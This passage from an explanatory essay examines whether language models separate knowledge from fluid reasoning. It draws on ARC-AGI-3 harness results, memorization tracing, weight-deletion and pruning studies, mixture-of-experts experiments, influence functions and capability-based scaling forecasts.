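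The Standard harness closely resembles the launch version, in which the model had no tools and only its written reply carried over to the next turn. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* mentions that ARC Prize changed the instructions to the model after launch because the original wording had affected GPT and Gemini models differently from others. The rise from 0.5 to 62.7 percent is therefore a close but inexact comparison. The 99.9 percent score comes from a different setup and should not be treated as a continuation of that rise.

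Rankings also depend on the harness. GPT-6.2 Astra has the only perfect score, but Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the Standard harness with 81.2 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 percent with an adapter and 49.8 percent without one.

Astra had to work out the rules of the games to score 99.9 percent, because the Provider Adapter contains no hints about them. Some critics credit the software for the score, as The Next Web does in its headline *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The adapter comes closer than the Standard harness to the conditions in which people played, since human players also remember what they were thinking one move earlier. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies.

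### Did models reason badly or forget?

In the spring, ARC Prize attributed the low scores to weak reasoning. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes two kinds of failure. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to settle on a wrong theory and act on it confidently. In one game, it decided it was looking at a progress timer that did not exist. GPT-5.5 had better ideas but did not commit to them. In the mirror game, it noticed the reflections, then considered whether the game was like Tetris, Frogger or Pong. These guesses look like attempts to recall a familiar game when the situation required a new idea.

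OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies another cause. The official harness threw away the model's hidden reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and short notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold about 42 screens at most. Under these limits, a model might well keep reopening questions it had already settled.

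OpenAI then tested GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games with retained reasoning and compaction. The score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model produced only a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an obvious interest in blaming the test, but ARC Prize later found the same effect with Astra. It ran Astra at six reasoning settings in both harnesses:

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
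|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The amount of reasoning before each move made a large difference when Astra used the Standard harness, perhaps because the model needed the extra reasoning to reconstruct earlier work it had lost. It made little difference when Astra could keep that work. The Standard harness therefore measures a mixture of memory and fluid reasoning.

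Even with its memory restored, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3 percent, below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester, so lost memory does not fully explain its low scores. With a harness called Schema, the same model scored 95.35 percent on the same public games. As Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, the model writes the game's rules as a computer program, checks the program's predictions against what happened, corrects the program, and uses it to plan. Schema reached 99 percent with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.

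Better memory added 25 points to the official score, and Schema's fuller method added another 57. Some of the second gain came from retries. When the model scored below 80 on a game, Schema reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. The rest of the gain suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol could already reason well enough to solve the games but did not approach them systematically unless the harness made it. If so, the low scores were due more to lost memory and poor method than to an inability to infer rules.

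ARC Prize would object that people supplied the method, and it warns that a harness can contain a lot of its designers' intelligence, especially when they have seen the games. In its own tests, a harness that researchers had built around three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one other game but left it at 0 on another. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* shows a similar range. A harness with as much human design as possible scored 95.3 percent on the public games, while OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent with memory and code tools, scored 5.2 percent in May.

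A much simpler harness gives the cleanest evidence about memory. *PRO-LONG* (2026) adds one thing to an ordinary coding agent, a complete log of the game that the model can search by writing code. The log raised the agent's score by 18.0 points. Tools for writing notes added little once the agent had the log. The log's benefit was clearest in games where the current screen does not show enough to work out the rules. With this setup, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.4 percent.

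### How the systems solved the games

By September, Astra was supplying much of the method itself. In the Standard harness, where it could carry forward only written notes, it invented a compact notation for each game. One game has colored arms that the player can lengthen or shorten, and Astra recorded a plan for it as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colors. In another, it wrote "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means the player was carrying nothing. Other notes listed the game's rules and the position of each control.

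Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's researchers had not seen a model do before.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in the PRO-LONG harness, where it could write and run code. In the maze game, Astra first wrote a program to find a path. It added rules for combat when it met guards, then a model of how the patrols moved. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against the screen. Schema requires a very similar process, but Astra did this without being required to.

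With the Provider Adapter at maximum reasoning, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to need far more exploration than people even after they could finish the games.

The open competition systems used smaller models and more elaborate software. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one that scored 87.22 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 percent on ARC-AGI-3 on the competition's public leaderboards. It uses an open-weight Qwen model. For the grid puzzles, several agents separately write and test programs that transform the example grids, then pass their solutions to another agent for revision. For the games, the agent tests ideas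 a few moves at a time and keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful code. Everything it learns about a game is in its context window or these files.

Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56 percent, but nobody won the $700,000 grand prize. Tufa Labs' earlier system, which won a milestone prize in June, also played by writing and running code. Alexis Fox and co-authors won the first prize for papers. They gave a model a complete history of the game to search.

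### Did fluid ability improve?

The best evidence for a real gain comes from comparing two OpenAI models with similar memory settings. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 percent with retained reasoning and compaction, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent with the same two features less than two months later. Even with the Standard harness, Astra did better on the harder, private games than Sol had done on the public ones with both memory features. A better harness can't explain that difference, so the model itself must have improved at these games.

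Astra could have improved by training on similar games. A developer can generate games with the same grid and controls as easily as grid puzzles, and a computer can check whether the player has won. Only OpenAI knows how much practice on such games Astra's training included. The private games have different mechanics from the public ones, which makes narrow practice less useful, but practice at exploring unfamiliar grid games in general could still help.

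Practice is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Claude Opus 4.6 was available before the full benchmark came out, when only three preview games were public, yet it reached 42.4 percent when PRO-LONG gave it a searchable log. Much of the ability to work out the rules was therefore present before developers could have trained on the released games, but testing with the launch harness hadn't revealed it.

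The evidence that practice raised scores is stronger for the older grid puzzles. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have similar scores on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 (81.7 and 83.9 percent), but they score 2.55 and 72.44 percent on the games of ARC-AGI-3. If the grid puzzles measured a general fluid ability, we would expect the two models' scores on the games to be closer. Differences in memory, harness or skill at long tasks could also produce the gap.

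Very narrow systems can also do fairly well on the grid puzzles. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. That is higher than the winning score in the 2025 competition, though the model is far too small to be useful for much else. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that solved 13.33 percent of the public evaluation puzzles. It searches for short rules that reproduce the examples, at a cost of $0.000035 per puzzle. A moderate score on ARC-AGI-2 therefore doesn't require general intelligence, but these results don't show whether a score of 95 percent does.

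Action efficiency also covers only part of Chollet's definition. It counts a player's experience with the game but not what the player learned beforehand, which the original ratio includes in the denominator. A model that had practiced on a million other games could get the same score as a person who had played none. The measure leaves out computation too. Astra's best-scoring run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid human testers about $13 per game attempted. Astra needs less experience of a new game than people do, but it could still be a much less efficient learner by Chollet's full definition.

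ARC Prize calls Astra's result a step change and "meaningful progress towards generalization". It also says, as it did at launch, that mastering the benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI", because the games are a closed format. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, every game has a fixed goal, and there is a complete set of rules for the player to find. Most real problems lack at least one of these features. The organization plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

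The most reasonable reading of the evidence seems to be that leading models have become very good at inferring unfamiliar rules within small, predictable worlds, which is a large part of what psychologists mean by fluid reasoning. It is no longer true of these models, as one could still argue in 2025, that they have a great deal of stored knowledge but almost no ability of this kind.

Agents do not automatically retain what they learn in a game. *Continual-ARC* (2026) gave agents ARC-AGI-1 tasks that came back later, so an agent could save a solution and reuse it. One agent solved nearly every puzzle, but even after it had seen all the tasks, it used 13.6 percent of its budget on each solved puzzle, while an agent with perfect memory would have used none. It had written down a rule for every task, but its harness showed it only six saved notes at a time and picked them before the task was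 known, so the agent saw the right rule on only 40 of 154 occasions. Another agent never reused an earlier correct answer. In Cattell's investment theory, people turn fluid ability into lasting knowledge as they learn. These agents could solve the puzzles, but they and their software mostly failed to turn the solutions into knowledge they could reuse.

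## Can knowledge and reasoning be separated within a single model?

Experiments on a single model can show whether knowledge and reasoning are separate inside it, but factor analysis can't, because it compares models with each other. In people, the most direct evidence came from brain injuries that removed one ability and spared another. Researchers can do something similar to a language model by deleting some of its weights. Unlike with people, they can also retrain it from scratch with a different design or different data.

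### Scoring the written steps

The simplest method uses only what the model writes. In *FAC²E*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) had 15 models answer questions in three steps. Each model first wrote down the relevant knowledge, then applied it to the question, then gave a final answer. The researchers called the first two steps "crystallized" and "fluid", after Cattell's theory.

Suppose a model is asked which sentence is correct English, "Nobody has ever left" or "Somebody has ever left". The crystallized step is to recall the rule that "ever" needs a negative word. The fluid step is to notice that only "nobody" is negative, which makes the first sentence the final answer.

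A program scored the first two steps by how much of a reference text's content they covered. The table gives results for questions about facts, common sense and the meaning of passages.

| Model | Crystallized step | Fluid step | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 74.6 | 24.7 | 26.5 |
| LLaMA 2 | 77.5 | 34.8 | 40.9 |
| LLaMA 2-Chat | 78.4 | 46.1 | 44.5 |
| GPT-4 | 81.9 | 54.8 | 69.4 |

The researchers conclude that training gives most models enough knowledge, but many have trouble using it. LLaMA 2-Chat is LLaMA 2 with extra training on instructions and human preferences. The extra training raised the crystallized score by only 1 point but the fluid score by 11.

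However, the two columns are hard to compare because the researchers built their reference texts in different ways. For the crystallized step, they filled in templates such as "The word [] is a negative polarity item". The prompts also contained worked examples, so a model could score well by copying the template's wording. For the fluid step, they used explanations that people had written for each question. A spread of 7 points on one scale and 30 on the other therefore doesn't show which ability varied more.

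The researchers also added the reference texts to LLaMA 2's input. Both texts improved its final answers, and the fluid text helped more. This is weak evidence that LLaMA 2 mainly lacked the fluid ability, because an explanation of how a rule applies to a question can nearly reveal the answer. The 15 models tested all date from 2024 or earlier.

### Tracing memorized phrases through a chain of reasoning

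In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for memorization within the reasoning steps themselves. A language model writes one token, a word or word fragment, at a time. The researchers used OLMo 2, a model with 13 billion weights whose training data anyone can search.

For each token, they took the 20 candidates that the model rated most likely at that point. They then counted how often each candidate follows the same preceding words in the training data:

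local memorization score = rank correlation between the model's probabilities and the training-data counts

A score near 1 means the model favored whatever most often came next in the training data. Two other scores are similar, but are based on how often the candidates occur together with important words from the question or from earlier in the answer.

In one example, the model had to count how often the fruit "pitanga" appears in a list, and it wrongly wrote "appearing 5 times". The local score for "5" was 0.81, while the score based on the question was 0.03, so the number may have come from a familiar phrase rather than from the list.

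Li and colleagues tested four tasks, each in a common and a rare version. The rare version of the GSM8K word problems used larger numbers, decimals or binary numbers, and accuracy fell from 82.0 percent on the common version to 25.6 percent. Correct steps had higher memorization scores than incorrect ones in the common versions of the tasks, but lower scores in the rare versions. Continuing familiar patterns seems to help on familiar problems and hurt on unfamiliar ones.

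Another task, capitalizing book titles, separates recall from step-by-step work. In the rare version, the model had to capitalize the first letter of the last word.

| Version | Answering directly | Writing out steps |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 87.5% | 26.7% |
| Rare | 47.8% | 53.1% |

The model could apparently retrieve the usual form of a well-known title directly, and writing out steps gave it more chances to make a mistake. The steps helped slightly when the usual form was the wrong answer.

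The study's main result is that local memorization accounts for up to 67 percent of wrong tokens. This means that, on ordinary word problems, the local score was the highest of the three scores for 67 percent of the wrong tokens. One score must always be highest, even if all three are low, so the figure does not show that the local scores were high.

Using the memorization scores to locate errors is a more informative test. Across all tasks, the highest-scoring token in a faulty step was wrong about 31 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for a randomly chosen token. So the scores contain some information about errors but miss most of them. A high score also doesn't prove that the model retrieved the answer. After "2 + 2 =", the most common continuation is also the correct one, so a model that calculated the answer would get a high score too.

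### Signals inside the network

A model's written steps may not match the computation that produced its answer, so other researchers look at the network's internal values. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted 24 benchmarks by whether they mainly require knowledge or reasoning, and looked for internal differences between the two groups. They warn that most tasks need both and that the labels describe a continuum.

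One measure was attention entropy. When a language model processes a token, it gives each earlier token a share of its attention, *p*, and the entropy describes how widely it spreads that attention:

entropy = −(sum of *p* × log *p* over all tokens)

The entropy is 0 if all the attention goes to one token and about 2.1 if it is spread evenly over eight. Another measure, sparsity, is the share of the network's internal values that are close to zero.

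The researchers ranked the benchmarks by sparsity in the early layers, but much of the apparent pattern depended on how the questions happened to end. When they added the same ending, "Answer:", to every question, the new ranking correlated at only 0.37 with the old one. Early sparsity did not differ significantly between knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, with or without the added ending.

Attention entropy did not separate the two groups either, but it varied more while a model was writing wrong answers than while it was writing right ones. This was true on a science knowledge test as well as on tests of logic and math.

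A third method gave a clearer contrast. The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the correct option in a multiple-choice question from the model's internal values just before it answered. The probe did well on two knowledge tests with all three models they tried. On a logic test and a math test, it did little better than always choosing the most common option for two of the models. For the third, Qwen2.5-7B, its advantage over that baseline was:

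| Test | Type | Advantage (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | Knowledge | 69 |
| BioMixQA | Knowledge | 22 |
| LogiQA | Reasoning | 18 |
| MathQA | Reasoning | 11 |

The two knowledge tests differ from each other much more than BioMixQA differs from LogiQA. The probe also can't detect an answer that the model doesn't have, so the figures for the reasoning tests may be low partly because those tests are harder. The overall pattern still makes sense, because a model can retrieve a fact as it reads the question but may have to write out several steps before the answer to a math problem exists anywhere in the network.

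This would be a difference in when the answer becomes available, which doesn't require separate parts of the network for knowledge and reasoning. Wang and colleagues make no causal claims, because they observed the models without changing anything inside them.

### Deleting the weights behind memorized text

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) changed the network itself in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*. Their method relies on the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. Some combinations of changes to many weights, called directions, raise the loss steeply, while others hardly affect it. The curvature of the loss describes how sharply it bends upward in each direction.

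A passage the model has memorized word for word depends on directions that matter a lot for that passage but very little for other text. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 1 for each of 1,000 passages, so its average is 1. Another has a curvature of 100 for one memorized passage and 0 for the rest, so its average is only 0.1. Deleting the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove memorized passages first and spare the skills that many texts draw on.

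The researchers tried this on a version of OLMo 2 with 7 billion weights. They split the weights in three of its 32 layers into components and estimated the importance of each one:

importance = how strongly its input pattern occurs × how strongly the loss responds to its output

They kept the most important components, which together made up 60 percent of the total, and set the rest to zero. The table shows how much of its original score the model kept on each kind of task.

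| Task | Share of original score |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a supplied text that contains the answer | 93–99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Math, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized passages | 3–16% |

This is causal evidence, since the researchers changed the weights and measured what happened. They used some memorized training passages to choose which layers to edit, but the model also lost most of a separate set of memorized historical quotations.

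However, the percentages are not corrected for guessing. If the original model scored close to chance on a logic test, it could keep all of its score after the change even if it never had any logical ability.

The edit doesn't separate knowledge cleanly from reasoning either. Accuracy on the names of companies' chief executives fell by 78 percent, while accuracy on countries' largest cities barely changed. The edit damaged rare facts much more than facts that come up often in training. It therefore seems mainly to separate parts of the network used for many texts from parts used for few, and common facts can rely on the same widely used parts as logic.

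The edit impaired arithmetic as well as recall of rare facts. One problem gives Seattle 20 sheep, Charleston four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse twice as many as Charleston, and asks for the total. The edited model still had the method for solving the problem but could no longer do the final sum. It wrote exactly the same steps as the original model and correctly found 80 and 160, but then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

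### Narrow weights can hold a general algorithm

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the damage to arithmetic, but their experiment can't distinguish between them. The model may have memorized individual sums, or it may calculate them with precise mechanisms that it uses for little else.

A study of a much smaller network shows that the second explanation is possible. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues examined a network that had learned addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. For example, the answer to 100 + 50 is 150 − 113, or 37. The network trained on about 30 percent of all possible pairs of numbers. At first it memorized those pairs and failed on the others. After much more training, it began to answer the others correctly too.

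Researchers call this sudden change grokking. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that a network usually becomes simpler during grokking, which suggests that a compact rule has replaced a long list of examples.

In this case, Nanda and colleagues could read the rule from the weights. The network turns each number into an angle, like the position of a clock hand, and adds the angles with a formula from school trigonometry:

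cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) × cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) × sin(*wb*)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers to add, and *w* is a multiple of 2π/113. The network then gives each possible answer *c* a score based on cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is correct. It does this for several values of *w* and combines the results, so the correct answer scores clearly higher than the others.

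The network can add pairs it never saw in training, so it isn't retrieving stored answers. Training has instead stored a procedure in its weights that is general within its task but works only for a clock with 113 hours. The network would need more training to handle one with 97.

If a large language model did arithmetic with circuits like this, it would rarely use them for other text, and deleting rarely used weights could destroy them as easily as it could destroy memorized sums. So the damage to arithmetic doesn't prove that the model had memorized its sums. Beckmann and Queloz argue that language models contain such circuits alongside memorized text and shallow shortcuts. On this view, asking which mechanism handles a particular task is more useful than asking whether a model reasons in general.

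### Learning in the weights and in the context

The addition network learned its rule by changing its weights. Language models can also learn a rule from examples in the context window without changing their weights. This is called in-context learning, and what the model learns this way is lost once the examples leave the window. In-context learning looks more like fluid ability than recall does, because the rule can be new to the model. But the ability to learn from context comes from training, so it must also depend on the weights.

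In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) tested whether using information in the prompt depends on a model's weights as much as recalling facts does. They pruned several models with up to 33 billion weights, setting a share of each model's weights to zero. One group of tasks required recalling facts. In another, the prompt contained the answer, which was sometimes made up and contradicted the facts.

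The hardest group required the model to learn a rule from 32 examples in the prompt. Each example had four whole numbers from −10 to 10 and a label, and the model had to label a new set of numbers. The researchers generated each rule at random, so the model could not have stored it.

The table shows how many weights they could remove before average accuracy fell by more than 5 percent of its original level.

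| Task | Weights removed |
|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 30–40% |
| Finding the answer in a supplied text | 50–60% |
| Using a made-up answer in a supplied text | 70% |
| Learning a rule from examples | 60–70% |

Jin and colleagues made one of the rule-learning tasks harder by putting more numbers in each example, and performance still held up after heavy pruning. This makes it less likely that the tasks were so easy that even a badly damaged model could do them.

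The same result also appeared without pruning, in a comparison of OPT models that had all trained on the same amount of text. Fact recall was more than 5 percent lower in the model with 13 billion weights than in the one with 30 billion. When the prompt supplied the answer, a model with 6.7 billion weights stayed within 5 percent of the largest one.

Pruning even improved some scores. One model got 9.7 percent better at using made-up answers, perhaps because its weaker memory of the real facts interfered less with its use of the text. Results on the invented documents in *MemoReason* suggest that a similar conflict between memory and text still affects recent models, though only slightly.

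Jin and colleagues suggest that every independent fact needs its own storage, while one small mechanism for learning from examples can serve many tasks. This fits the later finding by Merullo and colleagues that widely shared parts of the network support logic. Pruning the feed-forward layers hurt recall more than pruning the attention layers did, but in-context learning needed both about equally, so the two abilities aren't separated by location.

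These models are from 2023 or earlier, and sorting numbers by a simple rule is much easier than working out the rules of an unfamiliar game. The study shows that recall can fail while a basic kind of in-context learning still works. It did not test long chains of reasoning.

### Adding memory without adding as much reasoning

Both deletion experiments damaged recall first. This could happen even if recall and reasoning depend on the same mechanism, provided recall is more fragile. The case for separate abilities would be stronger if another experiment damaged reasoning but left recall intact.

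Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*, came close to showing this by changing the design of the network. A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them, so it can have many weights in total but use only a small number at a time. An ordinary, or dense, model uses all its weights for every token. The researchers trained both kinds from scratch, and their mixture-of-experts models sent each token to two of up to 256 experts.

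In a pure test of memory, the models learned phone books of random names and numbers. The largest phone book a model could memorize depended on its total number of weights. A mixture-of-experts model that used only 42 million weights at a time beat a dense model with ten times as many.

The reasoning test required the models to find the shortest path between two points in networks they had not seen before. Performance on this test depended mainly on how many weights the models used at a time, and adding experts did not reliably help.

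The researchers found a similar result on benchmarks after training models on about 65 billion tokens of general text or math. Mixture-of-experts models matched dense models of the same total size on factual questions but did worse on common sense and math.

There is a mathematical reason to expect this. The total number of weights grows roughly with the number of experts times the square of the network's width, which is how many values it can work with at once. At equal total size:

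width of the mixture model = width of the dense model ÷ √(number of experts)

With 64 experts, the mixture model is an eighth as wide as the dense model. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a one-layer model needs a certain width to tell whether two points in a network are two links apart, like two cities connected by flights with one change. A narrower model cannot do this, however many experts it has.

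A mixture model can, however, memorize separate items with fewer weights in use at a time than a dense model, because each expert can store its own share. Ignoring constants and smaller terms, a dense model needs about *n* weights to memorize labels for *n* random sequences, while a mixture model needs only √(*n* × *m*) in use at a time, where *m* is the width. For a million sequences and a width of 100, that is 10,000 weights instead of 1 million.

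The two studies provide causal evidence in both directions. Pruned models lost facts but could still learn from context. Mixture-of-experts models matched dense models on facts but reasoned less well. The evidence is incomplete because the studies used different models and different tests of reasoning. Jelassi and colleagues counted HellaSwag as a reasoning test, although Burnell and colleagues had labeled it a test of knowledge.

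The proof covers one pass through a single layer, but a model that writes out intermediate steps can use its network many times before answering. The result therefore doesn't mean that mixture-of-experts models reason badly, and many leading models use this design.

### Different needs for weights and data

Developers with a fixed computing budget can train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. For example, a budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations can train a model with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens, or one with 200 million weights on 5 billion. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) looked for the best balance for different skills. They used nine budgets, models with 40 million to 8 billion weights, and 19 sets of test questions.

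Larger models helped more with factual questions, and more training text helped more with code. This may have been because the training data contained about three times as much factual text as code, so Roberts and colleagues varied the mix at the smallest budget, from 22 to 85 percent factual text and from 11 to more than 80 percent code. Even with equal shares of factual text and code, factual questions needed more weights than code did. They suggest that facts are harder to compress and so take up more room.

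The best model size for code also rose as the share of code in the mix increased, so the capacity a skill needs depends partly on how much material there is to learn. Code is an imperfect stand-in for reasoning, since programmers have to know many commands and conventions. The researchers say they chose it to avoid defining reasoning. The difference was clearest at the smaller budgets, so it may matter less for today's leading models.

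More recent models show a similar pattern. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, knowledge scores rose more reliably with size than reasoning scores did within model families. The largest Gemma 3 model, for example, scored much higher than the smallest on knowledge but only modestly higher on reasoning. These models also differ in other ways, such as training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. The tiny model that did fairly well on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles is a more extreme case, since its 76 million weights could store very few facts.

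### Changing the prompt or the training

A prompt can affect reasoning and knowledge differently without changing any weights. Wang and colleagues asked 16 models to write out their reasoning before answering. Reasoning scores rose for 14 models and knowledge scores for 9, but only the rise in reasoning was statistically significant. We would expect this if written steps help a model work things out but can't supply facts it never learned. They may still help it retrieve facts it has learned.

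Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for some answers over others, provides related evidence. In the experiment by Wang and Heckel, a base model was given practice that showed it almost no correct answers, and it then nearly matched the math performance of versions tuned for reasoning. Such practice can't have taught it many new facts, so it must have become better at using what it already had, though this could include familiarity with the test as well as reasoning.

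Researchers have also tried to train reasoning before knowledge. In *Procedural Pretraining* (2026), models first trained on abstract sequences that were generated by simple algorithms and contained no facts about the world. They then trained on ordinary language, code or math, and the first stage improved the results of the second. The researchers compare this to infants playing with stacking blocks before moving on to more sophisticated reasoning and knowledge.

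Some of what helps a model reason can therefore come from data without facts, though it may not be a single, general ability. The earlier study *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) found that different kinds of abstract data improved different skills. If the data had built one general reasoning ability, we would expect each kind to improve the skills more evenly.

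### Reasoning with stored procedures

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked where a model's reasoning comes from. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion weights, and estimated how much each of 5 million training documents influenced the models' answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions.

The exact way to measure a document's influence would be to remove it and train the model again, which is far too expensive to do millions of times. The researchers used an approximation:

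influence = (direction that makes the answer more likely) × (inverse of the curvature) × (direction that makes the document more likely)

A document scores high if learning from it moves the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more likely. The curvature term adjusts for how sharply the loss curves in each direction. To check the method, the researchers removed high-scoring documents from a smaller stage of training and repeated that stage. Accuracy fell significantly more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

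The reasoning questions were simple math problems, such as finding the slope of a line. For a line through (1, 2) and (4, 11), the slope is (11 − 2) ÷ (4 − 1) = 3. A document that helped with one slope question usually helped with others that used different numbers. Different factual questions mostly relied on different documents.

The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question. They found the answers to 55 percent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 percent with the larger one. They almost never found the answer to a reasoning question, even when it appeared elsewhere in the sample. For most slope questions, the 100 most influential documents included several that showed how to calculate a slope, in code or in math.

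This is good evidence that the models did not retrieve their answers to these math questions, and some evidence that they learned the method from documents that explain it. The study covers only three kinds of simple problem, all of which the models could solve reliably, so it doesn't show what happens when no document contains a suitable method.

The sheep problem suggests how this result could be true even though arithmetic behaved more like memorized text than like logic in the weight-editing experiment. Choosing what to multiply and add is a procedure that many texts share, and it survived the edit. Getting an exact total may depend on weights that the model uses for little else. Those weights could hold either a set of memorized sums or a general circuit for calculation.

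This also limits what we can conclude about Gf and Gc from the deletion and design experiments. They show that changing a model can affect its recall of facts much more than its use of shared skills, or the reverse. But those skills include learned procedures, which count as crystallized in people and as stored knowledge in models. None of the experiments separates stored procedures from novel reasoning. A more direct test would remove a procedure, such as the one for finding a slope, and check whether the model could work it out again from more basic ideas.

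The rule-learning tasks of Jin and colleagues come closest to novel reasoning, because each rule was new. The researchers suspect that even on these tasks, the model relies on a small, general mechanism for fitting rules to examples. If so, that mechanism is itself a stored procedure, though it is general enough to find rules the model has never seen.

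## What do the profiles imply for forecasting?

Most forecasts of AI progress give each language model a single capability score and extend the trend. Experiments on single models suggest a weakness in this approach, because a change in size or design can improve a model's recall of facts more than its reasoning. But these forecasts can be accurate if the abilities the score measures usually rise together, as they have in most samples of models.

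### From computing power to a new task

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's performance from its training compute. Researchers usually fit them to one family of models, such as the small, medium and large versions of Llama 2. A family has only three to five models, and the fitted formula holds only for that family.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, combined data from many model families without training new models. Their method starts with a principal component analysis of benchmark scores. Across 77 models from 21 families, the first component captured nearly 80 percent of the variance, and the first three about 97 percent. The first component is close to an overall average, the second emphasizes math and coding, and the third mainly reflects programming.

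The next step relates the components to training compute, separately for each family:

capability = family's efficiency × log(training compute) + family's starting level

A straight line of this kind explained more than 90 percent of the variance in the first component within each family. Families differ in how much capability they get from the same compute, so compute alone is a poor way to compare models across families.

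The last step predicts success on a new task from the capabilities. It takes a weighted sum of the capabilities, adds a constant, and converts the result into expected success using the S-shaped curve of an item response model.

Suppose that only one capability matters for a task, with a weight of 1 and a constant of −3, and that each tenfold increase in compute adds one unit of capability. The forecast is then:

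| Training compute | Capability | Expected success |
|---|---|---|
| Current model | 1 | 12% |
| 10 times as much | 2 | 27% |
| 100 times as much | 3 | 50% |
| 1,000 times as much | 4 | 73% |

An ability can seem to appear suddenly when researchers test only a few models far apart in size. Such abilities are called "emergent", and Ruan and colleagues chose four tasks considered emergent, including unscrambling words and subtracting three-digit numbers. For the two word tasks, they fitted the curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, then predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that level, because too many of the weaker models already had nearly perfect scores.

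The components predicted the stronger models' scores much better than compute did. They often showed where scores would start to climb, even when the weaker models did only slightly better than chance. In May 2024 the researchers also published predictions for models that did not exist yet. In September they checked them against 20 new models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions for the four tasks held up well.

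The method can skip the compute step when a company keeps its training compute secret. Ruan and colleagues used this shortcut to predict GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks from the scores of weaker models. They also predicted how much stronger models would gain from writing out their reasoning, but researchers had already tried that technique on weaker models. The method could not have predicted the effect of a technique that nobody had used. All of these models also came out before the reasoning models of late 2024.

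### Do components or factors predict better?

Kearns compared this use of principal components with two alternatives, a factor analysis that accounts for model size and a forecast from size alone. For each of the 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, Kearns estimated the models' capabilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lower-scoring 80 percent of models to estimate how scores on the remaining task depended on those capabilities, and predicted the scores of the top 20 percent.

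The table gives the average squared error on those top models. The last column, calculated from the published errors, leaves out a task about people's schedules that all three methods predicted badly.

| Method | All 19 tasks | Without the schedule task |
|---|---|---|
| Factors, with model size included | 1.156 | 0.89 |
| Principal components | 1.473 | 0.99 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 | 2.35 |

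These errors are measured on a stretched scale that turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line. On a task with no guessing, an error of 1.156 is roughly like predicting a score of 50 percent when the true score is 75 percent. The error from using size alone is like predicting 50 percent when the true score is about 87 percent.

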